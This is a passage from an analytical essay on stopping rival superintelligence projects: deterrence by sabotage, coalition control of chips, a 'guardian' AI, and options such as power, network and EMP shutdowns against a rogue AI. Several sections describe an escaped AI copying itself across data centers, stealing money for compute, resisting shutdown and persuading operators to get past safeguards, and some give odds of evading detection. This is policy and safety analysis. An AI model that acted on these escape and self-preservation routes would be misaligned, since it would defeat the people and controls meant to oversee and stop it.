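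Critics object that nobody knows when to attack. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that automation will arrive so gradually that no single step will clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections have automated AI research taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid.

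The disagreement about speed is roughly the difference between the six-month project and the two-week one. Vagueness may help frighten a rival, but a guardian still has to decide for itself when to act.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. A rival that lost 11% of its chips would need about three more weeks to finish a six-month training run. If the guardian attacked repeatedly, once every three months, and each attack set the rival back by one month, a 12-month project would take 18 months. To stop the project, each attack would have to undo three months of work. In the policy exercises Abecassis has attended, sabotage slowed both countries but never halted AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability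 of repeated sabotage as an open question.

The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project if the project is all it stands to lose, because it would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack takes money and effort away from research. A state that carried on despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, which would make stronger action easier to justify.

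Military strikes are the least credible part of the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim can also deter the attacker. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research, though they think one might if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

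Better computer security would make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. But weak security would let criminals and terrorists steal the models. MAIM therefore needs projects to have security that keeps out small groups but that a superpower can still get through.

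History gives some reason to doubt that states would act. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would use enough force to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to recognize than a bomb, so leaders would more easily convince themselves that they could wait.

Most of these objections are weaker if the red line comes earlier. Abecassis suggests drawing it where a rival starts making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them, which would give a guardian months or years to respond. But even an early red line doesn't help against a small site that is hidden and hard to target.

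### States outside the coalition

A country that refuses to join an agreement has no duty to follow it, but MIRI's governance team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition could still restrain that country by controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. MIRI thinks no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition. An outsider's existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete, and inspectors in the coalition's data centers would stop it from renting more.

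The coalition would make it illegal for its citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. It would offer countries that joined supervised computing power, technical help and a share of the monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and be barred from selling AI services in the coalition's markets. If one of these countries seemed to be moving toward superintelligence, the coalition would escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling that country's hardware.

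MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. Sanctions severely damaged North Korea's economy, but it built nuclear weapons anyway. Opponents have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, which is better evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that it can stop one permanently.

Scarcity would also take time to work. Suppose a country outside the coalition has 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half and 10²⁷ FLOP in about four years. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and better methods divided that requirement by three each year, the country could have one in about 2.3 years by waiting 16 months before starting. If the coalition's research limits held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the country would need about 3.6 years. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects this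 to take many years for a country with little compute.

The argument is much stronger for small countries than for China. If China did not join, the coalition would face a rival that makes its own AI chips.

A member might also leave the agreement. The draft treaty gives a departing country 12 months to help neutralize its large groups of chips, and the country would remain subject to attack if it raced for superintelligence. A country that had already decided to race would have little reason to cooperate. MIRI also worries that other members might abandon the agreement and race too if they weren't sure they could stop that country.

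### After training ends

Controlling hardware gives the guardian the most leverage while a rival is still training its model. A finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and running it takes far less compute than training it.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, a third of the usual estimate for training. The compute needed to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore run the trained model on 30 trillion tokens. A person who spoke 21,000 tokens a day would take almost 4 million years to say that much.

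Running one copy of a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 reportedly needed 20,000 chips for training, but one copy would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. During training, the guardian could have stopped the project by cutting the power to one cluster. Afterwards, it might have to look for groups of 35 chips, with each group using about as much power as a small shop. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could hold about 285 copies.

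An AI that had escaped its owners could make the copies itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one that spreads to scattered data centers and steals money to pay for more computing. Rendall and colleagues argue that people couldn't simply switch off a superintelligence, because it would have strong reasons to prevent this and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running.

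Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing an AI from neutralizing it. Cutting power and network connections contains it, but dormant copies may survive on many different devices. If the guardian restores the power before removing them, the AI can start again. Even a guardian with a 99% chance of finding each of 300 copies, independently of the others, would have only about a 5% chance of finding them all.

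Control of chips still matters at this stage, because a stored copy can't do anything until it runs. The guardian can no longer prevent the model from existing, but if it holds most of the world's chips, it can keep the rival's copies few and slow and make further training difficult.

### Shutting down networks and power

In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) imagines an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a huge scale. He examines three responses that the United States might attempt quickly without other governments.

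| Response | What it would take | Likely cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions | 50–100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, or about 150 for a tenth of the world's land | Massive damage to electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings protect electronics, and nobody can predict the damage |
| Shutting down the internet | Control over network operators in many countries | Severe harm to finance, public safety and industry | The AI may find other routes, and existing copies survive |
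| AI that hunts the rogue AI or takes over its computers | Advanced hacking ability and freedom to adapt | People might lose control of this AI too | The rogue AI may be more capable |

The explosions would create a pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be well shielded. Other nuclear powers also could not easily distinguish the operation from a first strike.

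The internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the largest 10–20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would stop most name lookups after about a day, but an AI could use the numbers directly. Shutting down the internet would also force people to organize the search for surviving copies of the AI without it.

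Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most promising of the three, though still speculative. A hunting AI would have an important advantage if people gave it whole data centers to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. A guardian would get the same advantage from controlling chips.

Vermeer suggests that if the authorities know where the rogue AI is running, they might do better to cut power to a group of data centers or a region. He gives no cost estimate for this. Gruetzemacher includes shutting down critical power infrastructure in his most extreme class of responses, and warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

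Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together beforehand. His findings are less discouraging for a guardian that acts early, because he excludes local measures and assumes the AI has already spread or soon will.

### The guardian's own supply

A guardian AI also needs chips, electricity and networks, so a rival could attack it through the same chokepoints. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can defend a large above-ground data center, and this applies equally to the guardian's. A nuclear power that had not agreed to the guardian might regard it as another country's bid for dominance, and under MAIM, states should sabotage such bids.

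A worldwide halt in chip production would stop the guardian from replacing its own chips. Suppose it needs 100,000 working chips and 5% of its stock fails each year. It would have to start with about 167,000 chips to last ten years without new ones, and almost 3 billion to last the 200 years of Goertzel's Nanny. In practice, it would have to keep a factory running and guard it.

Emergency measures could disable the guardian along with its target. If it shut down the internet, it could lose contact with its inspectors, power meters and license servers. It would need separate communications and its own electricity before it could safely order such a shutdown.

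Mazarr recommends protecting AI infrastructure by dispersing, concealing and hardening it, and by building in spare capacity. Suppose a guardian has five sites and needs any three of them to work. If each site independently has a 10% chance of failing, the guardian has a less than 1% chance of failing, compared with 10% if it relied on a single site. But if one government supplies the power to three of the sites, it can shut the guardian down with a single order.

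People may want to keep that power, because if the guardian malfunctions or a tyrant takes it over, whoever operates its power stations and chip factories can refuse to supply it. But a rival could persuade or threaten the same operators, so this safeguard also makes the guardian easier to disable. If the guardian's data centers were hidden, other countries couldn't tell them apart from a rival project's.

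### Responses to a smarter opponent

Gruetzemacher argues that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if our defenses rely on physical and mathematical limits it can't overcome. He suggests manually operated emergency shutdown systems for power plants, and robots whose hardware requires cryptographic authorization before they act. These defenses have to be in place before the AI escapes, and they work only on the equipment that has them.

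Such defenses would force a smarter AI to rely more on riskier methods, such as persuading people. Suppose each attempt to persuade an operator has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being reported, and the guardian blocks further attempts after a report. The AI then has a 20% chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. If it has to persuade two operators separately, its chance falls to 4%. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than this, and nobody can measure that in advance.

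Cutting the power works even against a smarter AI if no copy is running elsewhere, and refusing it chips works if it needs more. Sanctions and threats work mainly on the people and governments behind a project, so they may be useless once an AI no longer depends on its makers. Sabotaging software is a contest of skill that a smarter AI would probably win. An AI built to hunt another would need to be nearly as capable as its target.

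Military strikes may also have to come before the project succeeds. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence first could prevent its opponents from attacking. Rendall and colleagues say that people guessing what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

For an AI that can escape, the deadline in the response-time condition is therefore when some version of it can first copy itself off the site, which may be before training ends. If that point came two-thirds of the way through the six-month project, the guardian would have about four months, enough for its 45-day response. In the two-week project, the guardian would have less than ten days to find the site, confirm what it was and cut the power.
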